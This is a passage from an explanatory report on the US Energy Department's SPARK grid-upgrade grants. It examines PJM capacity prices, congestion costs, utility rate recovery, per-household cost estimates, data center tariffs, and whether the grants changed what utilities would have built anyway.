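Import limits would matter more without the price cap. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap, the price was $554.72 in every zone except the one around Chicago, which reached its import limit and had a price of $776.69. For the roughly 20,900 MW of capacity that cleared in that zone, the difference is about $1.7 billion a year. The simulation assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without a cap. In the same simulation for the previous auction, the zone with the higher price was Dominion's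 in Virginia, and the difference was only $13. A line upgrade takes years, so a utility can't be sure which zone will need it most when it's finished.

Delays in building transmission upgrades can reduce their benefit. PJM says that late upgrades significantly affected the import limits for three zones, including Dominion's and the one that covers Baltimore and Washington, presumably by lowering them.

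Data centers have had a much larger effect on capacity prices. The market monitor calculates that existing and expected data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of PJM's last four capacity auctions, Utility Dive reports. PJM planned to hold its next auction in December 2026, but in November the monitor and state consumer advocates urged it to wait until it had removed data centers from its demand forecast (Ethan Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

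### What congestion costs the country

In *Transmission Congestion for 2024*, Shreve, Selker and colleagues (2025) estimated that congestion cost the country $12.3 billion that year. They scaled up the $8.3 billion that the seven organized markets reported, mostly as congestion revenue, to cover the rest of the country. S&P Global (2025) put the total for the organized markets at $7.9 billion.

Two of the four researchers who wrote the report for the Connected Grid Initiative have a stake in the subject. Julia Selker and Zach Zimmerman lead industry coalitions that promote grid-enhancing technologies (GETs) and advanced wires, as the WATT Coalition's *Federal Funding Will Support Advanced Transmission Technologies* shows. However, about two-thirds of the report's total comes from figures that market monitors had already published, and the Energy Department used the total in its July 2026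 draft. The other third is less certain because the researchers assumed that places without an organized market are about as congested as places with one.

Congestion revenue is also only a rough guide to what congestion costs society. Grid Strategies, the consulting firm that produced the national estimate, says in its *Note on the Use of Congestion Rents to Approximate Societal Costs* that calculating the true cost would require a model of a grid without congestion. Such a model needs data that plant owners don't publish, such as each plant's hourly fuel price. In the example, congestion revenue before the upgrade is $30,000 an hour. This is close to the $33,000 an hour that unlimited room on the line would save in producing B's power. But congestion revenue can rise after a useful upgrade, as it did when the data center arrived.

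Congestion revenue also rises with the price of gas. If higher gas prices raised the cost of running B's plants from $60 to $90, congestion revenue would double to $60,000 an hour, even though the line would carry no more power than before. Gas prices help explain why the national estimate rose from $6.7 billion in 2020 to $20.8 billion in 2022, then fell to $11.5 billion in 2023.

PJM's congestion costs rose from $1.75 billion in 2024 to $3.17 billion in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor. They reached $3.54 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

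Much of this year's increase in PJM's power prices came from a penalty. When no available plant can bring the flow on a line back within its limit, PJM's software normally values the violation at $2,000 per MWh. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), these penalties accounted for $14.75 of the average price of $72.54 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up from $5.32 a year earlier, which was 45 percent of the total price increase. In the example, a penalty would raise B's price to $2,030, and buyers would pay about as much in one hour as in 34 ordinary hours.

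PJM often triggers the penalty on purpose by entering a limit about 5 percent below the line's rating. It did this in 95 percent of the violations on 500-kilovolt lines, most of which occurred during a winter storm in January. Monitoring Analytics objects to the practice unless PJM justifies it with an analysis that considers, among other things, dynamic line rating (DLR). Some of the congestion might disappear if PJM stopped lowering the limits.

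Much of an upgrade's value can come from a small number of hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds, compared prices at 65 pairs of places from 2012 to 2023 and found that half the value of moving more power between them came in 5 percent of the hours, often when demand or the weather differed from the forecast. Upgrades that add little capacity in those hours will save much less than their average capacity suggests.

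### How much the upgrades could save

The studies below cover different technologies and measure different kinds of savings:

| What they studied | Where | Method | Result | Who did or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings adjusted for air temperature | Midwest | Estimate of congestion that consistent use would have avoided | $500 million over 2023 and 2024 | The regional operator's market monitor |
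| Switching lines to redirect power | Midwest | Estimate after the changes took effect | Over $100 million in 2024, including $57 million from one change | NewGrid, which sells the software |
| DLR, flow control and switching together | Kansas and Oklahoma | Simulation of the 2025 grid | $175 million a year for about $90 million up front | Brattle Group, for the WATT Coalition |
| New transmission lines | Four US regions | Economic study | Up to $15.3 billion | S&P Global, working with National Grid and others |

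The first result may be the most useful for judging SPARK's sensors. Shreve and colleagues attribute it to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator's monitor, which sells no equipment. The $500 million is about 14 percent of the $3.6 billion in congestion costs that the region reported for those two years. Sensors should get credit only for savings beyond that $500 million.

Much of the saving in the Kansas and Oklahoma study came from making room for new wind farms, which would replace more expensive power, so the study is a poor guide to a region where nobody is waiting to build a plant that would supply cheaper power. The $15.3 billion figure comes from National Grid's *New Study Finds Transmission Can Save Electricity Customers up to $15.3 Billion*. National Grid earns money from transmission lines, and the study is about building new lines rather than upgrading old ones.

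Vendors also publish figures that readers could mistake for savings. Gridraven, which sells dynamic line rating software, counted about $75 million in congestion costs on 42 of PJM's busiest lines between late March and early May 2026, Energy Central reports, but better ratings would have removed only part of that. PPL's projection that sensors on three lines would save $23 million a year is closer to what a customer would want to know.

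There is less evidence on how new wires affect prices. The Berkeley and GridLab study of reconductoring didn't measure prices after utilities replaced their wires. The work also requires outages, which can temporarily raise prices. In New York City, congestion costs rose from $15.7 million in 2023 to $52 million in 2024, largely because key lines were out.

The Berkeley laboratory found average price differences of $18 to $33 per MWh across the boundary between the eastern and western grids. If the extra 490 MW from Colorado's planned tie between those grids earned that much every hour, it would be worth roughly $77 million to $142 million a year, compared with a project cost of $1.2 billion. The actual value would probably be lower, because operators can't predict every price swing and each added megawatt narrows the price difference.

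The savings from the other SPARK projects depend on whether the lines are congested. Reducing congestion was the main reason for only 0.5 percent of the miles of line that utilities built, upgraded or rebuilt between 2016 and 2024, according to the Department of Energy. PJM has published a list of equipment with at least $2 million in congestion in 2024 for owners to consider for GETs, but it has no authority to make them install any (*List of Facilities with High Congestion*, 2025).

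### Where the utility owns the plants

Much of the Southeast and parts of the West have no organized market that sets a price for each location. There, a single utility, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, typically owns both the power plants and the lines, and it runs its cheapest plants first, up to the limit of what the lines can carry.

If one utility owned all the plants in the example, supplying B would cost it $123,000 an hour before the upgrade and $116,250 after it, so the average cost would fall from $41 to $38.75 per MWh. Customers usually pay for fuel through a charge that the utility adjusts from time to time, so the saving should reach them after a delay. They would save the $6,750 an hour in production costs rather than the $45,000 that buyers save in a market, because they had never paid $60 for power that cost $45 to produce.

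The data center would also raise their bills less. The average production cost would rise by just over a dollar, to about $39.84 per MWh, while the market price would rise by $15. These figures exclude the cost of any new plants or lines the data center needs.

A utility can also save by buying cheaper power from a neighbor at a price the two negotiate. It first has to reserve capacity on the lines, and the lines' owner turns down requests that would overload them. An upgrade lets the owner accept more requests. The Department of Energy notes that refusals are an incomplete measure of congestion because buyers may not ask when they expect to be turned down.

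Without market prices, outsiders have to estimate what more transmission would be worth. Two national laboratories simulated the Southeast's power system from 2016 to 2023 and found that links to neighboring regions were worth an average of $8.14 per MWh, with annual averages ranging from $6.51 to $11.71. A link between the Tennessee Valley Authority and the southern part of the Midcontinent operator's territory was among the three most valuable in both 2022 and 2023. However, the authority's SPARK project appears to upgrade lines inside its own network, so any savings for its customers would appear in their fuel charges.

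## Who pays for the upgrades

Taxpayers would supply $1.9 billion of SPARK's $5.25 billion. Electricity customers would repay most of the other $3.35 billion through their bills, plus interest and, where a private utility owns the line, a profit for its shareholders. If the households the department expects to benefit bore that whole cost, each would pay about $10 a year. Their bills would fall only if the upgrades saved them more than that.

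The federal share is about $14 per American household, paid once. The government runs a deficit, so it will probably borrow the money, which at 4.5 percent would cost about $86 million a year in interest. Taxpayers in the 24 states without a project pay too. But high-income households pay a much larger share of federal taxes than of the nation's electricity bills, so grants burden poor households less than higher electricity rates would.

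### How a utility recovers its money

A private utility pays for a line with a mix of borrowed money and shareholders' money. Once the line is in service, regulators add its cost to the rate base, the investment on which they allow the utility to earn a return. Each year the utility can then charge customers:

Yearly charge = (rate base × rate of return) + depreciation + taxes + upkeep

Depreciation repays the original cost in installments over the line's expected life. Each installment shrinks the rate base, so the return shrinks too.

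Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a line that should last 40 years. It borrows half the money at 5 percent, and regulators allow shareholders a 10 percent return on the other half, so the average return is 7.5 percent. The utility pays 25 percent income tax on its profit and $1.5 million a year for property tax and maintenance.

| | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to lenders and shareholders | $7.5 million | $6.6 million | $3.8 million |
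| Income tax | $1.7 million | $1.5 million | $0.8 million |
| Depreciation | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Property tax and maintenance | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total charge to customers | $13.2 million | $12.0 million | $8.6 million |

Over 40 years, customers would pay about $348 million for the $100 million line, though much of that would be paid in later years, when a dollar buys less. Actual charges are usually a little lower than those in the table, because tax rules let utilities postpone some income tax and regulators generally subtract the postponed amount from the rate base.

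Regulators normally leave grant money out of the rate base, so the utility doesn't charge customers for depreciation or a return on it. PPL's project would cost at least $143 million, and the grant covers $71.5 million. If customers pay 12 percent of the cost in the rate base each year, they would pay about $8.6 million a year with the grant, instead of $17.2 million without it. With the grant, that is less than $6 a year for each of PPL's nearly 1.5 million customers. They would pay slightly more in practice, because they would also pay for upkeep on the part of the line funded by the grant.

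Some SPARK recipients have no shareholders. The Tennessee Valley Authority and customer-owned electric cooperatives mainly need to cover interest, depreciation and upkeep. Under the same assumptions, their first-year charge would be about 9 percent if they borrowed all the money. Grid United, the developer of the Three Corners line, has no households to bill, so it would have to recover its costs from the utilities and other companies that use the line.

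Equipment with a short life costs more per year. If sensors last only ten years, a private utility's first-year charge would be about 21 percent of what it spent on them, but the total would still be small because sensors are cheap.

### How customer groups divide the cost

FERC approves transmission rates for most private utilities, many of which update them every year by formula. Customers in a utility's own area usually pay for local upgrades, while regional operators spread the cost of some larger lines across many utilities. State commissions generally decide how much of the total each group of retail customers pays.

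Transmission costs are often divided according to each group's share of demand in the busiest hours, because utilities build lines to meet that demand. Suppose an area has transmission costs of $100 million a year. In its peak hour, households draw 2,500 MW, ordinary businesses 2,000 MW and one data center 500 MW. Over the year, they draw an average of 1,200 MW, 1,300 MW and 500 MW, respectively.

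| How regulators divide the $100 million | Households | Businesses | Data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| By demand in the peak hour | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| By energy used over the year | $40 million | $43 million | $17 million |
| By demand in the peak hour, if the data center switches off | $56 million | $44 million | None |

A data center that runs day and night therefore pays less when regulators base charges on use during the peak hour, and it can avoid the charge entirely by switching off for that hour. Switching off can reduce the need for new lines, but other customers still have to pay for the existing ones. Texas has long billed large customers according to their demand in four summer peaks, and a 2025 state law required regulators to reconsider that method.

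A SPARK grant lowers these charges for everyone who pays them, so taxpayers also subsidize the data centers that use the upgraded lines. Wilson reports that some of the selected projects, including those in Alabama and Mississippi, are meant to provide grid capacity for data centers.

### About $10 a year for each household

The department expects the projects to lower costs for about 100 million people, who make up roughly 40 million households. If customers pay 12 percent of the recipients' investment each year, the charge is about $402 million:

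| | Investment | Yearly charge at 12% | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| What recipients are paying | $3.35 billion | $402 million | $10.05 |
| What the grants cover | $1.9 billion | $228 million | $5.70 |
| Total if there were no grants | $5.25 billion | $630 million | $15.75 |

Twelve percent is a reasonable figure for the first several years. At 9 percent, the rate for recipients without shareholders, the charge would be $7.50 per household, and at 13 percent it would be about $11. Businesses use more than 60 percent of the country's electricity, so households would pay only part of this directly and some of the rest through the price of goods and services.

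To break even, the upgrades have to save customers about $402 million a year. For a household that uses 900 kWh a month, the price of each kilowatt-hour would have to fall by about 0.09 cents. To cover the taxpayers' money as well, the upgrades have to save about $630 million a year, or 5 percent of the $12.3 billion that congestion cost the country in 2024, by the estimate in the previous section. That is a plausible target for projects on congested lines. Upgrades to lines that are seldom full would have to pay for themselves in other ways, such as by reducing outages or repairs.

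The average is $10, but the amount varies widely by area. Xcel is contributing about $950 million in Colorado, where it has about 1.6 million customers. That is 28 percent of what all recipients are paying. Without Colorado, the average falls to about $7.50.

Even if SPARK saves money, customers may not notice, because utilities are spending much more elsewhere. *SPP expands with new Colorado member, $22.8B transmission plan* (Walton, 2026) describes one transmission plan for the central plains that would cost nearly seven times as much as the SPARK recipients are contributing. At 12 percent a year, that plan would add about $2.7 billion to customers' annual costs, before any savings.

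### The promise to 100 million people

The Department of Energy did not say in its announcement how large the savings would be, when to expect them or how it counted the 100 million people. Its officials were less definite than its headline, saying that the upgrades "could" lower costs, according to Levy and Daly.

The department probably counted everyone in the areas that the recipients and their partners serve. Ohio has nearly 12 million residents and Indiana about 7 million, and the Tennessee Valley Authority supplies about 10 million people, so 31 projects could easily reach 100 million. Such a count would include people whose bills barely change, or rise because their utility's costs exceed the savings.

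The department probably has better information than it has released. Applicants had to demonstrate measurable improvements in capacity and in "system value (usefulness)", according to a copy of the funding notice on G2Xchange. If they estimated savings to do this, the department could publish the total and list the projects behind it.

Recipients have mostly promised more capacity. EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of Energy Selects Pitch Aeronautics for Grid Upgrade Plan* (2026) describes a $75.6 million project that seeks $37 million in federal money. The utility Ameren says its new wires could more than double capacity on two sections of line, but the article's summary does not state any savings for customers. The $4 billion estimate for Three Corners can't be compared with the line's cost without knowing how many years the estimate covers.

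### Colorado's $1.2 billion project

Colorado is a harder test because Xcel's new link to the eastern grid is expensive and, as Jaffe reported, customers will pay most of the cost. The federal share is $250 million of the $1.2 billion total, which leaves $950 million, or 79 percent. Wilson reports that Xcel is contributing an "80% funding match", which evidently means 80 percent of the total cost.

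Xcel's customers can't switch to another company. For-profit utilities in Colorado are monopolies supervised by the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to a briefing for the Colorado General Assembly. The commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending that the commission finds imprudent.

At 12 percent, Xcel's $950 million would cost customers about $114 million a year. How much of that reaches a household depends on how the commission divides it:

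| Assumption | Added cost per household |
|---|---|
| All 1.6 million customers pay the same amount | $5.94 a month |
| 1.4 million households together pay 40 percent | $2.71 a month |
| Bills rise in the same proportion as in Xcel's 2025 grid plan | $1.69 a month |

The last row uses Xcel's estimate for a different project. Weiser (2025) reported in *New state law underpins Xcel's $4.9B grid plan* that a $4.9 billion plan for local power lines would cost households about $8.71 more a month by 2029. That is only about a quarter of what the 12 percent charge would produce, even though households usually pay a large share of local line costs. Some of the spending may not have entered rates by 2029, and large businesses would pay part of the rest. The first row is the least realistic, because a factory pays far more than a household.

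State officials and Xcel expect savings to outweigh these charges. Governor Jared Polis said the project "means lower costs and fewer outages for Coloradans". Will Toor of the Colorado Energy Office said it would save money by giving the state access to clean energy from a much larger area, and Robert Kenney, the president of Xcel's Colorado division, also cited affordable power from across the region. The argument is sound in principle, because Colorado could import cheap power instead of burning gas when wind is strong on the plains, and sell its own surplus at other times. But Wilson's report of their statements includes no dollar amount.

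Toor also told reporters that the grant would let the project go ahead at a "lower cost to Colorado ratepayers", according to Best. Customers will pay less than if Xcel built the same project without a grant, because keeping $250 million out of the rate base saves them about $30 million a year. But their bills may not be lower than if Xcel had never built the project.

The larger link would add 490 MW. If it ran at full capacity every hour of the year, it would have to earn about $26.60 per megawatt-hour to cover the $114 million. Average price differences between the eastern and western grids have been $18 to $33, so the project could cover its costs in some places and lose money in others. Without the grant, it would have to earn $33.50, just above the top of that range. The grant may therefore determine whether customers gain or lose money.

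This test is too strict in one way, because the existing link is wearing out and Xcel would have to spend something just to keep it running. If a replacement of the same size cost $300 million, the extra 490 MW would account for only $650 million of Xcel's share and would need to earn about $18 per megawatt-hour. Better reliability is also worth something. But no link runs full every hour, and trade narrows the price difference that makes it profitable. Xcel's customers in the Texas Panhandle may also share the savings and the cost. On these figures, the project could plausibly save Coloradans money, but officials haven't shown that it will.

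The link is a small part of Xcel's planned spending. Penrod's *Xcel Energy rolls out $70B, 5-year capital plan focused on renewables* (2026) reports that the company has announced $70 billion in investment over five years across all its states. Energy Central's *$1.3 billion Xcel grid plan approved by regulators* reports that average residential rates in Colorado could rise 55 percent by 2029, by Xcel's own low-end forecast. That would add $55 to a $100 monthly bill, about twenty times the middle estimate in the table.

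### Why household bills are rising

The average residential price of electricity rose from about 13 cents per kWh in 2019 to 16.5 cents in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration, the department's statistical agency. That is an increase of 27 percent, compared with 23 percent for consumer prices in general. In 2025 the price rose by about another 5 percent, nearly twice the rate of inflation, to a little over 17 cents. For a household that uses 900 kWh a month, the 2025 increase added roughly $86 a year, more than eight times the $10 estimate for SPARK.

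Spending on wires is one of the main causes. Major utilities invested about $51 billion in local distribution lines and $28 billion in transmission in 2023, according to the Energy Information Administration. Both figures had more than doubled in 20 years, after adjusting for inflation. The Energy Department said in 2023 that 70 percent of transmission lines were more than 25 years old, as NTD's *Energy Department Announces $1.9 Billion for Projects Strengthening Power Grid* (2026) notes. Utilities would have to replace many of these lines even without new data centers.

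Fuel costs change more quickly. The benchmark price of natural gas rose from about $2.20 per million British thermal units in 2024 to about $3.50 in 2025. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units of gas to produce a megawatt-hour, so its fuel cost rose by roughly 0.9 cents per kWh. Customers can end up paying most of that increase in a market where gas plants usually set the price. The effect is much smaller for a utility with mostly nuclear or hydroelectric plants.

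Storms and fires add the most to customers' bills in particular states. California regulators allowed the state's three largest utilities to collect about $27 billion from customers between 2019 and 2023 for wildfire prevention and insurance. After a major hurricane, Gulf Coast utilities add charges to bills for years to pay for repairs.

Researchers disagree most about data centers. In a 2025 study, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that inflation-adjusted electricity prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2024. That seems to conflict with the conclusion of PJM's market monitor that data centers added $29.4 billion in capacity costs.

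Each finding can be right for its own period. A utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sales of 10 billion kWh has to charge 10 cents per kWh to cover them. If a data center buys another 1 billion kWh and needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 9.1 cents. But if the utility has to invest $1.5 billion to serve the data center, at an annual cost of 12 percent, the charge rises to 10.7 cents. The Berkeley data end in 2024, when many utilities still had spare capacity, so they don't cover the jump in PJM's capacity price from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day in June 2025.

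Evidence from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, partly supports both views. The legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share under existing rates, but estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's costs by 2040. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted about $4.3 billion in 2024 projects in seven PJM states that connected data centers to the transmission system and that customers in general paid for.

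On this evidence, data centers were not the main cause of higher bills nationally up to 2024, but they have since become a major cause in PJM. SPARK can help with the part of the increase caused by congestion. It does little about old distribution lines, wildfire insurance or a region-wide shortage of power plants.

### Charging data centers for their own costs

Many states are creating special rates for very large customers. The main danger for households is that a utility builds for a data center that uses less power than it requested or never opens. American Electric Power's Ohio utility requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Dominion's 14-year contracts in Virginia have a similar 85 percent minimum for wires and a 60 percent minimum for generation.

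Suppose a utility spends $120 million on lines for one data center and recovers the cost through a yearly charge of $14.4 million. If the data center pays only for what it uses and uses half, other customers cover $7.2 million a year. If its contract requires it to pay at least 85 percent of the charge, they cover at most $2.2 million. This protection weakens when the contract ends. If that happens after 14 years, customers still owe $78 million on the lines, which have a 40-year life. If the data center then leaves and no one else needs the lines, households and businesses pay the balance.

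Colorado has taken a more flexible approach. In December 2025, The Colorado Sun reported that regulators were requiring Xcel to follow a set of "principles" when negotiating with data center developers. Far more money is at stake than in the SPARK project. An earlier Colorado Sun article reported that Xcel said in 2025 it would need to spend $22 billion by 2040 to keep up with potential demand from data centers in the state. At 12 percent, that would eventually cost about $2.6 billion a year, or $1,650 per existing customer if data centers paid none of it.

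Texas has struggled to set firm terms for connecting data centers to the grid. On June 10, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility commission and grid operator to protect households from data center costs, and the agencies told him in July that they were acting on it (Lopez 2026, *Texas utility agencies say they're taking action to protect ratepayers*). Two months later, the commission dropped a nonrefundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Without such a fee, utilities are more likely to build too much in response to speculative requests.

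Special rates work best for equipment that serves one customer, such as a new substation. A SPARK line serves everyone on the network around it, so regulators can't easily tell how much of its cost a data center caused. Special rates also don't stop a data center's demand from raising the regional price of power, which households pay even if the data center covers every cost on its own bill.

### The pledge of March 2026

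In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" that President Trump had announced in late February. NTD reports that the companies agreed to pay more for the electricity their data centers use, and that Trump said they could also build their own power plants, "so that no one's prices will go up".

The companies don't set electricity rates, so keeping the promise depends partly on utilities and regulators. A company can offer to pay the full cost of a new line, but the utility needs a contract or an approved rate to charge the company that amount. The pledge also covers only the companies that signed it. Many data centers belong to developers that rent them out, and a tenant's promise doesn't bind the landlord who signs the contract with the utility.

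A company that builds its own power plant for a data center puts less pressure on regional supply, but only once the plant is running. If the data center opens first, it has to draw on existing plants in the meantime, which can raise prices for everyone. The company may also rely on the grid when its plant breaks down, and other customers will pay for that backup unless regulators charge the company for it.

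None of the seven companies is known to be contributing to the $3.35 billion. If their data centers use the upgraded lines, the companies will probably pay for them through the same transmission rates as other large customers, after taxpayers have covered 36 percent of the cost.

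## Whether the projects needed federal money

On the day of the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he didn't know whether the 31 projects would have happened without federal money. Levy and Daly reported that many recipients had been considering their projects before the department offered the grants, but Wright said they hadn't "quite pulled the trigger". The histories of individual projects fit that description. For many of them, the grant probably affected the timing or amount of work more than whether it would happen.

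### What a grant can change

Economists use the word additionality for the difference between what happens with a subsidy and what would have happened without it. Suppose a utility is considering a $60 million upgrade that would save its customers $8 million a year for 40 years, and the department offers to pay half.

| What the utility would have done without the grant | What the $30 million changes |
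|---|---|
| Never built the upgrade | Customers save $8 million a year that they would not have saved |
| Built it three years later | Customers save an extra $24 million, because the savings start earlier |
| Built it at the same time | Nothing on the grid, but taxpayers cover $30 million of the cost |

A grant can also make a project larger. While the department was designing the GRIP program, the GridWise Alliance (2022), an industry group, told it that for many applicants "additional" investments would mean expanding and speeding up plans they already had. When SPARK opened, Julia Selker, who heads the WATT Coalition, predicted that the money would help utilities "scale up their ambitions and timelines". Both groups had reason to welcome the grants, but they described faster and bigger projects, not ones that would never exist without the money.

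The funding rules only partly guard against paying for work that would have happened anyway. The Department of Energy's notice requires Grid Resilience projects to be "supplemental to existing or planned" efforts. Applicants in that category also had to report what they had spent on resilience over the past three years and what they planned to spend over at least the next three. The other two categories, which account for more than three-quarters of the money, have no such rule.

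Every applicant had to explain why it needed the department's money, given its other sources of funding, but the answer counted for only 2.5 percent of the score. Reviewers gave the same weight to the applicant's financial commitment, including its financial strength and ability to cover cost overruns. A company that scores well on that criterion can often afford the project without a grant.

### What the projects' histories suggest

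PPL was already rebuilding one 230 kV line near Montour at its own expense and had to plan other rebuilds because of corrosion. It would probably have had to do much of the SPARK work eventually, even without the grant. In Colorado, Xcel's link to the eastern grid was wearing out, so some kind of replacement was likely. The grant may have determined the replacement's size and timing, since the head of the state energy office said the money would let Xcel move much faster.

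Entergy invests billions of dollars a year and could have paid for all the sensors without its $13.7 million grant. The grant may still have mattered if it gave managers a deadline or made the project easier to defend to state regulators.

Three Corners may depend on its grant more than the other projects do, because its developer, Grid United, has no households to bill. But Grid United had been working on the route for years, and the $250 million grant is only about an eighth of the estimated $2 billion cost.

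Utilities are also doing a lot of this work outside the program. Industrial Info Resources is tracking more than $15 billion in US reconductoring and rebuilding projects, according to its *U.S. Boosts T&D Overhauls with SPARK Investments*. That is nearly three times SPARK's total, although the figure includes local distribution lines and may include some SPARK projects.

### The argument about utility profits

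Critics of the industry have an explanation for why utilities hadn't pulled the trigger. According to an earlier version of Levy and Daly's report, they say utilities avoid cheap efficiency measures because they make more money from expensive projects. The argument has four steps:

1. Regulators let a private utility earn a return on the capital it invests, but usually not on its running costs.
2. Sensors need little capital, and a software subscription may count entirely as a running cost.
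3. When an upgrade relieves congestion, the savings go mainly to customers rather than to the line's owner.
4. A utility that wants to increase its profits will therefore prefer a new line to a set of sensors.

On PPL's line between Harwood and Susquehanna, sensors would cost about $1 million and a second circuit at least $40 million. If shareholders put up half the money and regulators allowed them a 10 percent return, their first-year profit would be $50,000 on the sensors and at least $2 million on the circuit.

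However, shareholders have to invest $20 million to earn that $2 million. They come out ahead only if the allowed return is higher than what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk:

Shareholders' yearly gain = (s − r) × K

Here s is the return regulators allow, r is the return investors require, and K is the shareholders' capital. If investors require only 8 percent, they gain $400,000 a year from the second circuit and $10,000 from the sensors. If they require the full 10 percent, they gain nothing from either project, and the reason to prefer the circuit disappears.

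The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out this theory in a 1962 paper, *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*. A company minimizing its costs adds capital until another dollar of it produces no more than another dollar of labor or other inputs. Averch and Johnson showed that when s is higher than r, a regulated monopoly keeps adding capital past that point, because each extra dollar also raises the profit it may keep. It therefore spends more than it needs to for the same output.

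Their model assumes that regulators always hold profits at the limit. In practice, many state commissions leave rates unchanged for several years, and a utility can keep what it saves until the next review, which gives it some reason to cut costs. The incentive is weaker for transmission because many utilities update their transmission rates every year.

Early tests of the theory had mixed results. In separate 1974 studies, Léon Courville and Robert Spann found that electric utilities used too much capital, but William Boyes found no such effect in 1976. More recent evidence mostly supports the theory. Meredith Fowlie found in 2010 that coal plants under traditional regulation were more likely than plants in competitive markets to choose pollution controls that needed a lot of capital. In 2022, Karl Dunkle Werner and Stephen Jarvis estimated that raising the allowed return on shareholders'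 money by one percentage point increased a utility's new investment by about 5 percent.

None of these studies covered line sensors. They support the idea that utilities favor capital spending, but don't show how many useful sensors utilities have passed over for that reason.

PPL, a for-profit company, chose sensors for Harwood–Susquehanna. When a utility has more good projects than it can finance, or than regulators will approve, it loses little by saving $40 million on one line, because it can invest the money in another. Data center growth has put many utilities in that position, which should weaken their motive to avoid sensors.

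The argument also applies poorly to new wires, which add to a utility's capital. A grant reduces the amount on which the utility earns a return. If PPL had been certain to build its SPARK project anyway, and investors required an 8 percent return, the $71.5 million grant would cost its shareholders about $0.7 million a year in lost gains. PPL may have applied because the project would otherwise have been delayed, or because lower bills make it easier to win approval for other spending.

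The recipients also include customer-owned cooperatives and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which have no shareholders to reward, so something besides profit must also have been holding projects back.

### The utilities' answer

The Edison Electric Institute, which represents for-profit utilities, denies that its members neglect new technology. Its chief executive, Drew Maloney, told Levy and Daly that they make a "significant investment" in it every year.

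The institute has projected that its members will invest more than $1.1 trillion from 2025 to 2029. That total includes power plants, local lines and much else, so it doesn't show how much will go to sensors or advanced wires. SPARK's $1.9 billion is less than 0.2 percent of the total, which makes the grants look less necessary, since a general shortage of money can't explain why large utilities had not acted.

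Utilities have other reasons to be slow to adopt sensors. Operators who rely on a wrong forecast could overload a line, and the utility would take the blame for any blackout. If the forecast is right, customers get most of the savings. A cautious manager could therefore reject sensors even if regulators allowed no profit on new lines.

Operators also have to learn when to trust the new ratings, and engineers have to connect them to control systems and market software. The Department of Energy's notice allows SPARK funds to be spent on training only if the training is specific to operating and managing the technology, which should cover operators learning to use dynamic ratings.

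Another obstacle is that planners usually decide whether an area needs a new line by studying the hours when the grid is most strained, and dynamic line rating (DLR) may add little capacity in those hours. Sensors that would relieve congestion on most days may therefore not replace any planned lines.

### How Europe compares

Selker also said that American utilities lag behind those in places like Europe in adopting these technologies. Her coalition represents the companies that sell them, but independent evidence supports the claim, at least in comparison with Europe's leading adopters.

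Belgium's grid operator, Elia, was using dynamic line rating (DLR) on connections to neighboring countries by the mid-2010s, when nuclear plant outages left the country short of power. PPL, an early adopter by American standards, began using it in 2022. In the Netherlands, TenneT has been rewiring major 380 kV lines to raise each circuit's capacity from 2,500 to 4,000 amperes.

In Britain, National Grid installed 48 power flow control devices on five circuits in 2021 and said they freed 1.5 GW of capacity. An American company, Smart Wires, supplied the devices, so the United States already had the technology.

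National Grid is a for-profit company, but British regulators have given it different incentives. Since 2013 they have set a target for a transmission company's total spending, including both capital and running costs, and let the company keep part of what it saves. German planners have a rule that they must optimize the existing grid first, then strengthen it, and build new lines only after that.

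These examples show that some European operators started earlier, but they don't show how large the gap is today. No count of equipped lines appears to cover both continents on the same basis. Some European countries have done much less than Belgium, while American Electric Power's rewiring in Texas and the savings from switching in the Midwest show that parts of the United States have kept up. SPARK would put grid-enhancing technologies on nearly 21,000 miles, or about 3.5 percent of the country's roughly 600,000 miles of transmission line.

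### Other ways to get the upgrades built

If utilities have the money but not the motive, a grant may be the wrong tool. Paying half the cost of a $1 million set of sensors saves customers $500,000, but it also halves the utility's already tiny profit. States and federal officials have tried or proposed several alternatives:

| Remedy | Status | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| State laws requiring studies | In force in Ohio, Minnesota, Virginia, California and other states | Reports, but no clear count of added upgrades |
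| Oregon's 2025 law requiring plans and action | In force, with a 2030 deadline for the first plans | Too early to judge |
| Letting utilities keep part of the savings | Used in Britain, but not adopted by US federal regulators | No national results in the United States |
| Federal planning rules | Adopted, with regions still putting parts into effect | Little evidence yet |
| REWIRE Act | A bill in Congress that does not appear to have become law | None |

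Ohio's House Bill 15, which the governor signed in May 2025, led to the state utility commission's February 2026 report on these technologies. The commission then won one of SPARK's largest grants. The report may have helped it meet the department's short application deadlines, so the state law may have helped it win the federal money.

Minnesota's 2024 law requires owners of large transmission networks to identify where those networks are congested and evaluate whether grid-enhancing technologies would help. Virginia requires utilities to assess the technologies in their long-term plans, and California requires studies of both these technologies and reconductoring. A utility can meet such a requirement by studying an option and rejecting it. Oregon does require utilities to carry out the cost-effective parts of their plans by 2030, but the utility makes the first judgment about which parts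 are cost-effective.

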